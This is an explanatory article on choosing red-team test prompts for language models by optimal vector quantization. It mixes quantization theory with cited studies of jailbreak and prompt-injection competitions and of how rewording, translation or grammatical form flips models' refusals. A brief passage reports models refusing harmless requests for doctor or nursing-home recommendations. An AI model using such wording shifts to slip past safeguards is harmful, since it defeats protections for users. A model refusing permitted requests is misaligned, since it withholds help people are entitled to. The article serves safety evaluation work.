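# Choosing red-team test prompts by optimal vector quantization

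## The selection problem and the idea of a quantizer

Optimal vector quantization is the problem of replacing a probability distribution with a small number of points, placed so that a random draw from the distribution is, on average, as close as possible to the nearest point. Engineers first studied it to transmit signals efficiently. The same problem arises whenever a few examples have to represent a large set, as in the safety testing of language models, where testers can now generate far more test inputs than they can use.

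Red teaming means giving a model inputs meant to make it misbehave, for instance by leaking private data or explaining how to hurt someone, and recording what it does. The model under test is called the target model. For years people wrote these inputs by hand, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, call labor-intensive and error-prone. The usual remedy is to have a second language model, the attacker, write them, since it can produce a great many. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker of modest size against a smaller defender in three runs, each on one graphics processor, and collected 110,592 attacks. Each run had 24 training jobs, and in each job the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, so a run produced 384 attacks per request.

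Crowds of people produce collections of attacks of a similar size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants tried to get AI agents to follow hidden instructions. After removing duplicates, the organizers had 271,588 attempts, 8,648 of them successful. They found the duplicates by hashing, which reliably catches only exact copies, so an attack with one changed word counted as new.

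We call a collection like this the pool. Many of its prompts are rewordings of one another. Rewarding an automated attacker for variety may not fix this, because *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can earn such rewards by varying the wording around a few strategies.

Nobody can make full use of a pool this big, because every prompt requires at least one run of the target and a person or another model to judge the response. A team that wants a regression test, meaning a fixed set of prompts that it reruns on each new version of a model, has to choose a subset. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model with a harmful behavior, for a total of 2,679. The organizers of an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), first filtered the submissions with a stricter automatic judge and then kept up to five per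 pairing, for a total of 4,700. Quotas spread a test set across models and behaviors, but the attacks chosen for a single pairing could all be the same attack in different wordings.

To do better than a quota, a tester needs some measure of how similar two prompts are. The common choice starts from an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more that a neural network assigns to a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors. Each prompt is then a point in a space, and choosing a test set is a geometry problem. It is far from settled whether distances in that space reflect what matters for safety, but quantization theory is built on a given distance.

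### Points, cells and error

The reference distribution *P* is the probability distribution over prompts that the tester wants the test set to represent. The simplest choice gives every prompt in the pool the same probability. A quantizer is a set of *n* points, $\Gamma = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, that represents *P*. Here the points are the selected prompts.

Each selected prompt $x_i$ has a cell $C_i$, the set of all prompts nearer to $x_i$ than to any other selected prompt. (These are called Voronoi cells, and any fixed rule can settle ties.) The weight of the cell, $w_i = P(C_i)$, is the probability that a random draw from *P* lands in it. If every prompt in the pool has equal probability, $w_i$ is the fraction of the pool inside the cell.

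The quantization error measures how badly the selected prompts stand in for everything else:

$$e_r(\Gamma, P) = \left( \int \min_{1 \le i \le n} |x - x_i|^r \, dP(x) \right)^{1/r}$$

The formula takes the distance from a random prompt drawn from *P* to the nearest selected prompt, raises it to the power *r*, averages over all draws, and takes the *r*-th root to return to units of distance. The result is the mean distance when *r* = 1, while *r* = 2 gives large distances more weight.

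An optimal quantizer is a set of *n* points with the smallest possible error. In *Introduction to Vector Quantization and Its Applications for Numerics*, Pagès (2015) explains that the definition uses the nearest point because any other rule for assigning draws to points can only make the distances longer. He also proves that an optimal set exists under a mild condition on *P*, and that the smallest possible error falls with each added point until each distinct member of the distribution has its own point.

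The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is simple enough to work by hand. Take *n* = 4. The best points are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. They cut the interval into four cells of length 1/4, with a point in the middle of each. Inside a cell no draw lies farther than 1/8 from the middle, and all distances from 0 to 1/8 are equally likely, so the mean distance is 1/16. For general *n* the best points are the midpoints $(2i-1)/(2n)$, for *i* from 1 to *n*, and the error is

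$$e_r = \frac{1}{2n\,(r+1)^{1/r}}$$

which gives 1/16 for *n* = 4 and *r* = 1, and about 0.072 for *r* = 2. Pagès notes that on the interval this optimum is the only one, whatever the value of *r*.

Four evenly spaced points that include the ends, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, have a mean distance of 1/12, a third more than the optimum, because half the reach of each end point lies outside the interval. Three well-placed points, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, also have a mean distance of 1/12, and adding a fourth that duplicates one of them does not reduce it. Four points drawn at random have a mean distance of 7/60 on average, nearly twice the optimum.

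The same thing happens in a pool of prompts. Suppose a pool has ten prompts whose embeddings lie on a line. Seven are rewordings of one request and sit at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.06. The other three are unrelated to that request and to each other, and sit at 1, 2 and 3. If the tester can keep four prompts, keeping the middle rewording and all three unrelated prompts gives the smallest mean distance, 0.012. Leaving out any one of the three raises the mean distance to about 0.1. A random choice of four prompts from this pool includes all three only one time in thirty.

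For a pool with *r* = 2, minimizing the quantization error is the same task as k-means clustering, a standard method of sorting data into groups around centers. *Convergence Rate of Optimal Quantization and Application to the Clustering Performance* (Liu and Pagès, 2018) sets out the correspondence. However, a tester can't use k-means without modification, because its centers are averages of embeddings, and the selected points have to be existing prompts that can be sent to a model.

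### Where the theory came from

Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, date the history of the subject to 1948, though they found similar ideas in print as early as 1898. The 1948 work concerned pulse-code modulation, which sends a continuous signal such as a voice as a string of numbers, each rounded to one of a limited set of levels. Rounding loses information, and engineers wanted levels that would keep the loss as small as possible. In 1957, Stuart Lloyd of Bell Laboratories derived conditions that the best levels must meet, for any finite number of levels, and a procedure for finding levels that meet those conditions. His work circulated for 25 years before it appeared in a journal as *Least Squares Quantization in PCM* (Lloyd, 1982). The paper starts from the fact, long known to engineers, that levels should be closer together where the signal is more likely to fall.

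Vector quantization rounds several numbers at once. One example, from Bourne, Cagnetti and Roper's *Optimality of the BCC lattice among 3D lattice quantizers* (2026), is compressing an image by reducing its palette. The full range of colors is the distribution, and the reduced palette is the quantizer. Early video software, including QuickTime, used vector quantization. *A Quantization Problem Posed by Adaptive Streaming* (2026) describes a related problem in operations research, the old question of which standard sizes to stock, as quantization with an extra constraint and a one-sided penalty.

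Gray and Neuhoff credit Bennett with the first analysis of quantization for large *n*, in 1948, and Panter and Dite added to it in 1951. Both works dealt with signals rounded one number at a time. In his doctoral thesis in the 1960s, Paul Zador studied how fast the error shrinks for vectors as the number of points grows. Boutoille and Pagès (2026) write in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* that a later extension by Bucklew and Wise contained a gap, and they credit the first fully rigorous proof to Siegfried Graf and Harald Luschgy's book of 2000.

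In the 1990s mathematicians found another use for quantizers, in numerical integration, and Graf, Luschgy and Pagès (2010), in *The local quantization behavior of absolutely continuous probabilities*, mention mathematical finance as a further field of application. Say that someone needs the average of a function *F* over *P*, and *F* is expensive to evaluate. They can evaluate it at the *n* points of a quantizer only, and weight each value by its cell:

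$$\mathbb{E}\,F(X) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, F(x_i)$$

This use is the closest to red teaming. If *F* is 1 where the target misbehaves and 0 where it doesn't, the left side is the target's failure rate over all of *P*, and the right side can be computed from only *n* test prompts.

In work on language models, "quantization" usually means storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. That is also rounding to a few levels, but it changes the model, whereas selecting test prompts shortens the list of prompts and leaves the target model unchanged.

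### Three jobs for a test set

The best selection of prompts depends on the purpose of the test set. A tester may want to estimate how often the target fails, find as many different failures as possible, or supply varied examples for training. A set that suits one purpose well can be poor for the others.

Estimation needs a number, and the usual one is the attack success rate, the share of attempts on which the target misbehaves. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, it went from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same name covers other quantities as well. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common version that counts a request as a success if any of up to *K* attempts at it works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

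$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

so an attack that works 1% of the time scores 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety. The judge matters just as much. In their experiments, attacks translated into less common languages scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for stock phrases of refusal, and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that a comparison of two success rates means something only if both rates estimate the same quantity.

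The natural quantity to estimate from a selected test set is the failure rate over *P*, with the judge and the number of attempts held fixed. This estimate needs the weights. If the target fails on all seven rewordings in the pool of ten prompts and on nothing else, its failure rate over the pool is 70%. It fails on only one of the four selected prompts, so the unweighted estimate is 25%. Giving that failure its cell's weight of 7/10 brings the estimate back to 70%. Weighting can't recover the failure rate over *P* from a test set made up of attacks that have already worked. Each of the 2,679 attacks in the competition's benchmark beat some model once, so a new model's score on them reflects how well old attacks carry over to it.

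The weights hardly matter when the goal is to discover failures. Seven successful rewordings of the same prompt count as one failure, and an odd prompt at the edge of the pool is as useful as a common one, perhaps more so if nobody has tried anything like it. Zhao and colleagues frame automated red teaming in roughly this way, as a search for varied prompts that all elicit responses above a harm threshold. They treat responses above the threshold the same, whether they score 0.83 or 0.96 for harm.

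For discovery, it also helps to look at the results along the way. Once the target has failed near some prompt, another run in the same spot is unlikely to reveal much, and it is better to test elsewhere. A tester who is estimating a rate and chooses prompts this way has to correct for it afterwards. Quantization error is a poor guide to discovery in one respect, because it is an average over *P*. A region with a probability of one in ten thousand barely changes that average, so an optimal set of a few hundred prompts may well ignore the region and miss any failure in it.

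In training, the target or its successor learns from the attacks. OpenAI does this on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attacker whose prompts are used to train the company's production models, and which is also used to evaluate them. They want an attacker that does not collapse into a single style, because variety makes training against it more effective. Tava explains that repeated attacks give the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from.

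Training also involves a selection problem. One round in Tava's experiment yields 3,072 attacks, and the defender trains on at most 64 that succeeded. It also trains on up to 32 harmless requests, which someone looking for failures would discard, so that it keeps answering ordinary questions. A training set can be far larger than a list that people have to read, so a few rewordings do less harm in it, and they may even help the model recognize an attack in different wording. The training set can't also serve as the test set, because the model may pass by having learned those prompts. Tava therefore kept the attacks used for evaluation out of training.

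## What a small quantization error guarantees about a model's failures

In the pool of ten prompts, weighting each of the four selected prompts by the size of its cell gave the correct failure rate, 70%, because the target failed on all seven rewordings. If it had failed on six of them and refused the middle one, which the tester kept, the true rate would have been 60% and the estimate zero. So a small quantization error guarantees nothing about failures without an assumption about how the target's behavior varies from one prompt to the next.

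### Moving one distribution onto another

A probability distribution over prompts spreads a total mass of 1 over the space of prompts. We can turn one distribution into another by moving this mass. If moving a mass *m* over a distance *s* adds $m\,s^r$ to a total, then the Wasserstein distance $W_r$ between the two distributions is the *r*-th root of the smallest possible total.

Say that *P* has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while *Q* has three quarters at 0 and one quarter at 1. The cheapest plan moves a quarter of the mass from 1 to 0, so $W_1 = 1/4$ and $W_2 = \sqrt{1/4} = 1/2$. Someone could also move everything at 1 to 0 and send a quarter of the mass the other way, but that costs 3/4. In general,

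$$W_r(P,Q) = \left( \inf_{\gamma} \int |x-y|^r \, d\gamma(x,y) \right)^{1/r}$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all possible plans. A plan specifies how much mass goes from each *x* to each *y*, and it must use up all of *P* and deliver exactly *Q*.

Suppose *Q* can have mass only at the selected prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, in any proportions. The smallest possible distance between *Q* and *P* is then exactly the quantization error. The proof has three steps.

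1. No such *Q* can be closer. Under any plan, mass that starts at *x* ends at some selected prompt, so it travels at least the distance to the nearest one. Averaging the *r*-th powers of these distances over *P* gives $e_r(\Gamma,P)^r$, and therefore $W_r(P,Q) \ge e_r(\Gamma,P)$.
2. One *Q* gets that close. Send all mass to the nearest selected prompt, which costs exactly $e_r(\Gamma,P)^r$. Each $x_i$ then receives the mass of its cell, $w_i = P(C_i)$. The distribution with weight $w_i$ on $x_i$ is therefore at distance $e_r(\Gamma,P)$ from *P*.
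3. Let the points vary too. The least distance from *P* to any distribution on *n* points is the smallest value of $e_r(\Gamma,P)$ over all sets of *n* points, which is the error of an optimal quantizer.

Canas and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Probability Measures with respect to Optimal Transport Metrics*, state the first two steps as lemmas and credit Pollard with first suggesting the connection for k-means. Neither step requires the points to be optimal. The cell weights are the best weights for any selection of points, including one limited to real prompts from a pool. Canas and Rosasco also show that if the tester knows *P* only through a sample and estimates the weights from it, the distance to *P* can't be smaller than with the exact weights.

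Testers often ignore the weights and report the share of test prompts on which the target fails, which gives every prompt a weight of 1/*n*. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (Quattrocchi, 2024) studies quantizers with this restriction. Their error is never smaller than the optimal error with free weights, because free weights can also be equal. Each point must be assigned exactly 1/*n* of the mass, even if some of that mass is far away.

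In the pool of ten prompts, giving the four selected prompts equal weights raises $W_1$ from 0.012 to 0.89, because nearly two thirds of the rewordings' mass has to move to unrelated prompts. The prompts at 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 2 work better with equal weights, giving a $W_1$ of 0.20. But three of those four are rewordings of the same request, so requiring equal weights brings back the repetition the tester wanted to remove.

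A heuristic argument by Quattrocchi suggests that, for large *n*, the points of an equal-weight quantizer are distributed roughly like *P*. If *r* is smaller than the dimension and *P* is well behaved, the error shrinks at the same rate with equal weights as with freely chosen ones. If *r* is larger than the dimension, the error can shrink more slowly with equal weights, because a leftover mass of up to 1/*n* may have to cross a wide gap.

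### From distances to failure rates

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the target fails on prompt *x*, with the judge and the sampling settings held fixed. The true failure rate is the average of *f* over *P*, and the weighted rate on the test set is $\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$. Splitting the average by cells gives the difference between them:

$$\int f\,dP - \sum_{i=1}^n w_i f(x_i) = \sum_{i=1}^n \int_{C_i} \big(f(x)-f(x_i)\big)\,dP(x)$$

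Suppose that *f* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, so that $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$ for any two prompts. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Inside the cell $C_i$, the difference $f(x)-f(x_i)$ is then at most *L* times the distance from *x* to its nearest selected prompt. Adding up the cells gives

$$\left| \int f\,dP - \sum_{i=1}^n w_i f(x_i) \right| \le L\, e_1(\Gamma,P)$$

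Since $e_1$ is never larger than $e_2$, a tester who minimized $e_2$ can use that number in its place.

Luschgy and Pagès (2014), in *Greedy vector quantization*, give a version of this inequality and show that it can't be improved without assuming more about *f*. In their example, *f* is the distance to the nearest selected point. In red teaming, this would be a target whose probability of failing on a prompt is *L* times the distance to the nearest test prompt. The target never fails on a test prompt, so it gets a perfect score, but its true failure rate is $L\,e_1$ (as long as no prompt is farther than 1/*L* from the test set).

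The bound is weak for realistic numbers. If *L* = 2, the failure probability can climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of one half. With $e_1 = 0.3$, the bound is then 0.6, or 60 percentage points, which is useless if the target's true failure rate is 1%. Both values are reasonable because embeddings are often scaled to length 1, which puts any two of them at most 2 apart.

Compare a tester who draws 500 prompts at random from *P*, runs the target once on each and reports the plain share of failures. The standard error is

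$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{500}} \approx 0.0044$$

or about 0.4 percentage points. The formula doesn't involve *L*, the embedding or the dimension. To get the bound down to the same figure with *L* = 2, the tester would need an $e_1$ of about 0.002, and the number of prompts this takes grows very fast with the dimension.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a standard error describes the typical error, while the bound describes the error for the worst target that the assumption allows. The actual error of a quantized test set may be far below its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

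The guarantee is stronger if *f* is smoother. Lemaire, Montes and Pagès (2020), in *New Weak Error bounds and expansions for Optimal Quantization*, explain that in one dimension, if the slope of *f* changes by at most *M* per unit of distance, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} M e_2^2$. The bound squares the quantization error, so an $e_2$ of 0.1 contributes a factor of 0.01. The square appears because each point of an optimal quantizer for *r* = 2 is the mean of its cell, so the error from the linear part of *f* averages to zero within each cell. A real prompt is almost never exactly the mean of its cell, so red teaming loses most of this advantage. It's also hard to believe that refusals vary this smoothly.

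### Being sure to reach a failing region

A tester looking for failures needs at least one test prompt in each region where the target fails, not the average of *f*. The relevant number is the covering radius, the largest distance from any prompt in the region considered to its nearest selected prompt.

Suppose the target fails on every prompt within distance $\rho$ of some possible prompt *z*. If the covering radius is at most $\rho$, the selected prompt nearest to *z* is within $\rho$ of it, so the target fails on that selected prompt. If the covering radius is larger than $\rho$, some possible prompt has no selected prompt within $\rho$, and a target that fails only within $\rho$ of that prompt passes the whole test.

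This guarantee doesn't need a reference distribution or a value of *L*, but the failing region has to contain a ball of useful size, which a scattering of isolated failing prompts does not. The ball's center also has to be a possible prompt, since large parts of an embedding space don't correspond to any text. If the target fails only some of the time inside the region, the tester has to run the prompt repeatedly to see a failure.

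A small average distance doesn't give this guarantee. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, a single prompt at distance 1 from the test set adds only 0.0001 to the mean distance, but it makes the covering radius at least 1.

A small average error $e_1$ limits how much probability can lie near the center of a failing ball that the test set misses. If no selected prompt lies within $\rho$ of $z$, then every prompt within $\rho/2$ of $z$ is at least $\rho/2$ from the test set. These prompts contribute at least $\rho/2$ times their probability to $e_1$, so their probability is at most $2e_1/\rho$. With $e_1 = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the test set can miss the failing ball only if its inner half has a probability of 4% or less. With $e_1 = 0.3$, the bound is 120%, which rules out nothing. Minimizing the covering radius is a different selection problem from minimizing $e_1$.

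### Do similar prompts fail alike?

The rate bound holds only if the target fails at similar rates on nearby prompts, and a single pair of prompts can show that a proposed value of *L* is too small. If two prompts lie 0.05 apart, and the target always fails on one and never on the other, *L* is at least 20. With $e_1 = 0.3$, the bound is then at least 6, which is uninformative because two rates can't differ by more than 1.

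Several experiments have looked for such pairs. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks and prepared four other versions of each, including a paraphrase and a translation. They sent all five versions to five models at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe answer in at least one other version. To rule out chance, they also ran the original wording five times on two of the models, and none of the requests changed from safe to unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to 14.9% of the requests in the original wording, and to 27.8% in at least one of the five versions.

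Some versions may have altered the request. Leaving out those that the judge considered altered lowered the last figure only to 25.9%. More seriously for our purpose, Zhou and colleagues compared their paraphrases with the originals by spelling, not by embedding, so nobody can compute *L* from their results. A translation may be near the original in one embedding and far from it in another.

A request's grammatical form also affects how often models fail. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms and tried them on 16 models. They counted a request as a success if it produced a harmful answer at least once in ten tries. The success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for each model's worst form than for the original form. Counting over ten tries exaggerates the change in *f*, though. If a request's failure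 probability per try rises from 1% to 10%, its probability of failing at least once in ten tries rises from 10% to 65%.

The same experiment suggests why an embedding may not reveal the problem. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, using only the original form. It detected harmful requests about equally well in every form, with around 70% accuracy. The models represented the harm similarly in each form but still responded differently. An embedding that captures meaning well would place these prompts close together, where the Lipschitz condition does not allow large jumps.

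Harmless prompts show jumps as well, which matters when the failure under test is an unnecessary refusal. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) studied requests for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other services. The models never refused one phrasing, but they refused two others 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. The prompt's format can also affect refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several models refused a harmless task more often when the prompt didn't insist on an answer, although the format made almost no difference on another task. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that replacing one word lowers refusals in small open-weight models, but on harmful prompts the harmfulness score rose by at most 0.04.

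Separately, a model's response to the same prompt can change with the random seed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts on four modest-sized models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5–12%. Some of these changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical answers different labels. Counting partial answers as refusals cut the average share of prompts whose label changed from 24.9% to 11.4%.

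*f* can be smooth even if the target's answers change from run to run. A target that fails half the time on every prompt, for example, has a perfectly flat *f*. But the variation between seeds makes *f* harder to measure, especially when the weights are unequal. In the pool of ten, the middle rewording has a weight of 7/10, so if the target fails on it half the time, a single run adds either 0 or 0.7 to the estimate.

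How rough *f* is depends heavily on the model. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps prompts onto a grid and marks the squares where a harm score exceeds 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 occupied squares were marked, and they formed one large region that a few well-spread prompts would easily find. GPT-OSS-20B had 146 marked squares out of 227, mixed in with safe ones, and GPT-5-Mini had none.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found a similar spread when they translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages. Olmo-3.1-32B failed on 0% of the English originals and 13.7% of the translations, while Llama-3.3-70B failed on 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations. Qwen3.5-27B failed on at most 0.5% of either. A model that fails so rarely can't have many flips, though its few failures may still be isolated.

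### Smoothness on average

A defender of quantization can reply that the Lipschitz condition asks for too much. Write $\bar f_i$ for the average of *f* over the cell $C_i$. The error of the weighted estimate is exactly

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(\bar f_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

so the target may behave erratically inside a cell, provided that the selected prompt is about as likely to cause a failure as the average prompt around it. Even that needn't hold in each cell if the gaps cancel out over the whole set.

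Zhou and colleagues provide some support for this. Although the outcomes of many individual requests changed, the average unsafe rate over the five models stayed between 8% and 13% for every version, and only one of 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant increase. But *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to prompts can significantly change the attack success rate itself, so the averages aren't always stable.

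Quantization helps only with the part of *f* that varies smoothly across the space. Suppose the gaps are noise, independent from cell to cell, with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly the value for a target that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With 500 cells of equal weight, the typical error is $0.1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.4 percentage points, the same as for 500 random prompts. With unequal weights, the typical error is larger than for a random sample of the same size.

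A test set with a small quantization error may still make the target model look safer than it is. An optimal set favors prompts near the middle of their cells, which tend to be ordinary wordings. If odd wordings near the edges cause more failures, every chosen prompt underestimates its cell's failure rate, and these errors don't cancel out across cells.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) provides the best evidence that a prompt's neighbors carry some information about its failures. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts five times each on two small models, and then 150 times each in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in the first five runs, but 16% of these failed at least once in the 150. They then ranked the 4,923 prompts by how many of each prompt's 20 nearest neighbors had failed in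 the first five runs. In the top tenth of the ranking, these hidden failures were 2.31 times as common as among all 4,923. The figure for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, was 1.82.

This effect is real and holds between different requests, because the procedure didn't use prompts with the same intent to predict each other. But 2.31 times 16% is 37%, so most of the prompts that looked riskiest produced no failures in 150 runs.

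Work on routers, programs that decide which model should answer a query, also suggests that nearby prompts get similar results, in this case for ordinary questions. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) defines a smoothness condition much like the Lipschitz one. On two benchmarks, the similarity in which models did best on two queries fell steadily as the distance between the queries grew, with correlations of −0.815 and −0.875. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that using a query's nearest neighbors to predict which models will answer it correctly works about as well as using trained routers.

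However, *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that over 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbors came from the same family of benchmark questions, and that choosing a model by the family's average worked nearly as well as using the neighbors. The embedding may capture little more than the kind of question. For a tester, this would mean that *f* is smooth from topic to topic but possibly rough within each topic, where the rewordings of a prompt lie.

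A tester can check this directly, most simply by drawing a few extra prompts at random from each cell, running the target on them, and comparing their average result with the result for the cell's selected prompt. The weighted sum of these differences estimates the test set's error. The extra prompts also give an estimate of the failure rate that doesn't assume smoothness.

A more informative check is to take many pairs of prompts, run each prompt *K* times, and plot the squared difference between their observed failure rates $\hat f$ against the distance between the prompts. Chance inflates these squared differences, and subtracting $\hat f(1-\hat f)/(K-1)$ for each prompt in the pair removes the inflation on average. If the curve starts near zero and rises gradually, distance is informative about failure rates. If it starts high, even close neighbors differ, and a smaller quantization error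 won't help much. *ProEval* (2026) builds the same idea into a Gaussian process over prompt embeddings, which treats nearby prompts as likely to have similar scores.

The number of runs and the choice of pairs both matter here. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of getting through five runs without a failure, and a 22% chance of getting through 150. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts in clusters of paraphrases and compared each refused prompt with its five nearest accepted ones. They kept a paraphrase only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original. For vectors of length 1, this allows a distance of up to 0.89, three times the $e_1$ in the example above. Paraphrases alone may therefore provide very few pairs at short distances, which matter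 most.

The result also applies only to the model the tester measured. When Klerings and colleagues trained a model on more varied grammar, its success rate for the worst form fell from 85% to 8%. A team that reruns a fixed test set on new versions would have to remeasure the smoothness for each one.

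## How many prompts are needed, and where an optimal set puts them

The tester in the earlier example needed an $e_1$ of about 0.002 to guarantee an estimate of the failure rate as precise as 500 random prompts typically give. The number of prompts needed to reach that value depends mostly on the dimension *d*, the number of independent directions in which the prompts vary.

A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in *d* dimensions has $\varepsilon^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. So *n* balls of radius $\varepsilon$ can cover the unit ball only if $n\varepsilon^d \ge 1$, which means $n \ge (1/\varepsilon)^d$. For a covering radius of 0.25, the lower bound is $4^d$, which is 4 points in one dimension, 16 in two and 1,048,576 in ten. If the possible prompts fill a unit ball in ten dimensions, and the model fails on every prompt in some ball of radius 0.25, a tester needs at least a million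 prompts to be sure of hitting that ball wherever it lies. That is almost four times the 271,588 attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

The average error obeys a similar limit. Suppose *P* is uniform on the unit ball. Balls of radius *t* around the *n* selected prompts cover at most a fraction $nt^d$ of it, so at least $1 - nt^d$ of all draws lie farther than *t* from every selected prompt. Integrating this over *t* up to $n^{-1/d}$ gives

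$$e_1 \ge \frac{d}{d+1}\, n^{-1/d}$$

for every *n* and every choice of points. The table compares one prompt at the center of the ball with the best that 500 prompts could possibly do.

| Dimension *d* | Mean distance, 1 prompt | Lower bound, 500 prompts | Factor in *n* that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1,024 |
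| 20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | about a million |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.79 | about a billion |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.91 | about $10^{24}$ |

In ten dimensions, getting $e_1$ down to 0.3 takes at least 65,000 prompts, and getting it down to 0.002 takes more than $10^{26}$. This method won't give a useful worst-case guarantee on a failure rate unless the prompts vary in very few directions.

### Zador's theorem

The bound above is for one simple distribution. Zador's theorem gives the exact rate for almost any *P* with a density. Write $e_{r,n}(P)$ for the error of an optimal quantizer with *n* points, and *h* for the density of *P*. If the average of $|x|^{r+\delta}$ over *P* is finite for some $\delta > 0$, then

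$$\lim_{n \to \infty} n^{1/d}\, e_{r,n}(P) = C_{r,d} \left( \int h(x)^{\frac{d}{d+r}}\, dx \right)^{\frac{d+r}{dr}}$$

For large *n*, the smallest possible error is therefore close to the right-hand side times $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error requires $2^d$ times as many prompts, whatever the shape of *P*. With ten times as many prompts, the error falls by 90% in one dimension, by 21% in ten dimensions and by 7% in thirty.

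The constant $C_{r,d}$ is the value of the limit for the uniform distribution on the unit cube. In one dimension it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(r+1)^{-1/r}$, which agrees with the formula for the interval in the first section. For *r* = 2 in two dimensions it is about 0.40, and the best cells are regular hexagons. Boutoille and Pagès note that the value in three dimensions is still a conjecture.

*Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (Pagès, 2007) gives the approximation $C_{2,d} \approx \sqrt{d/17.08}$ for high dimensions. The corresponding constant for a square grid is $\sqrt{d/12}$, so even in high dimensions the grid's error is only about 19% larger than the optimum. But a grid with just two positions in each direction has $2^d$ points, which is about a billion at *d* = 30.

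The integral measures how widely *P* spreads. If *P* is uniform on a region of volume *V*, the factor reduces to $V^{1/d}$, so doubling every length doubles the error. An uneven *P* on the same region has a smaller factor. Suppose 90% of the mass is spread evenly over a tenth of the volume, and the rest evenly over the other nine tenths. With *r* = 1, the error is then 0.36 times that of the uniform distribution when *d* = 1, and 0.85 times when *d* = 10. At *d* = 10, the uniform distribution needs over five times as many points to reach the same error.

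The moment condition excludes distributions with so much mass far from the center that a few distant draws could dominate the error. It always holds for embeddings of length 1.

### Why the theorem holds

*Asymptotics of the Quantization Problem on Metric Measure Spaces* (Aydin, 2025) outlines Graf and Luschgy's proof, which starts from the uniform distribution on a cube.

1. Cut the cube into $m^d$ smaller cubes, and put a copy of the same quantizer in each, shrunk by a factor of *m*. There are now $m^d$ times as many points and the error is *m* times smaller, so $n^{1/d}$ times the error is unchanged. An optimal set can only do better. From this it follows that $n^{1/d} e_{r,n}$ converges to its smallest value, which is $C_{r,d}$.
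2. Take a distribution with a constant density on each of finitely many cubes. If a cube with density *h* gets *k* points per unit of volume, it contributes an amount proportional to $h\,k^{-r/d}$ per unit of volume to $e_r^r$. One more point there lowers the total by an amount proportional to $h\,k^{-r/d-1}$. In the best division of points this gain is the same in every cube, so *k* is proportional to $h^{d/(d+r)}$. Putting this *k* back into the total gives the integral in the theorem.
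3. Approximate a general density by such cubes. An inequality called Pierce's lemma, which comes from placing points at random, controls the error of the approximation, including the mass far from the center.

The second step leaves out the case where a draw's nearest point lies in the next cube. The full proof handles this case with what Boutoille and Pagès call the firewall lemma, which adds a few points to the quantizer to keep the search for the nearest point local.

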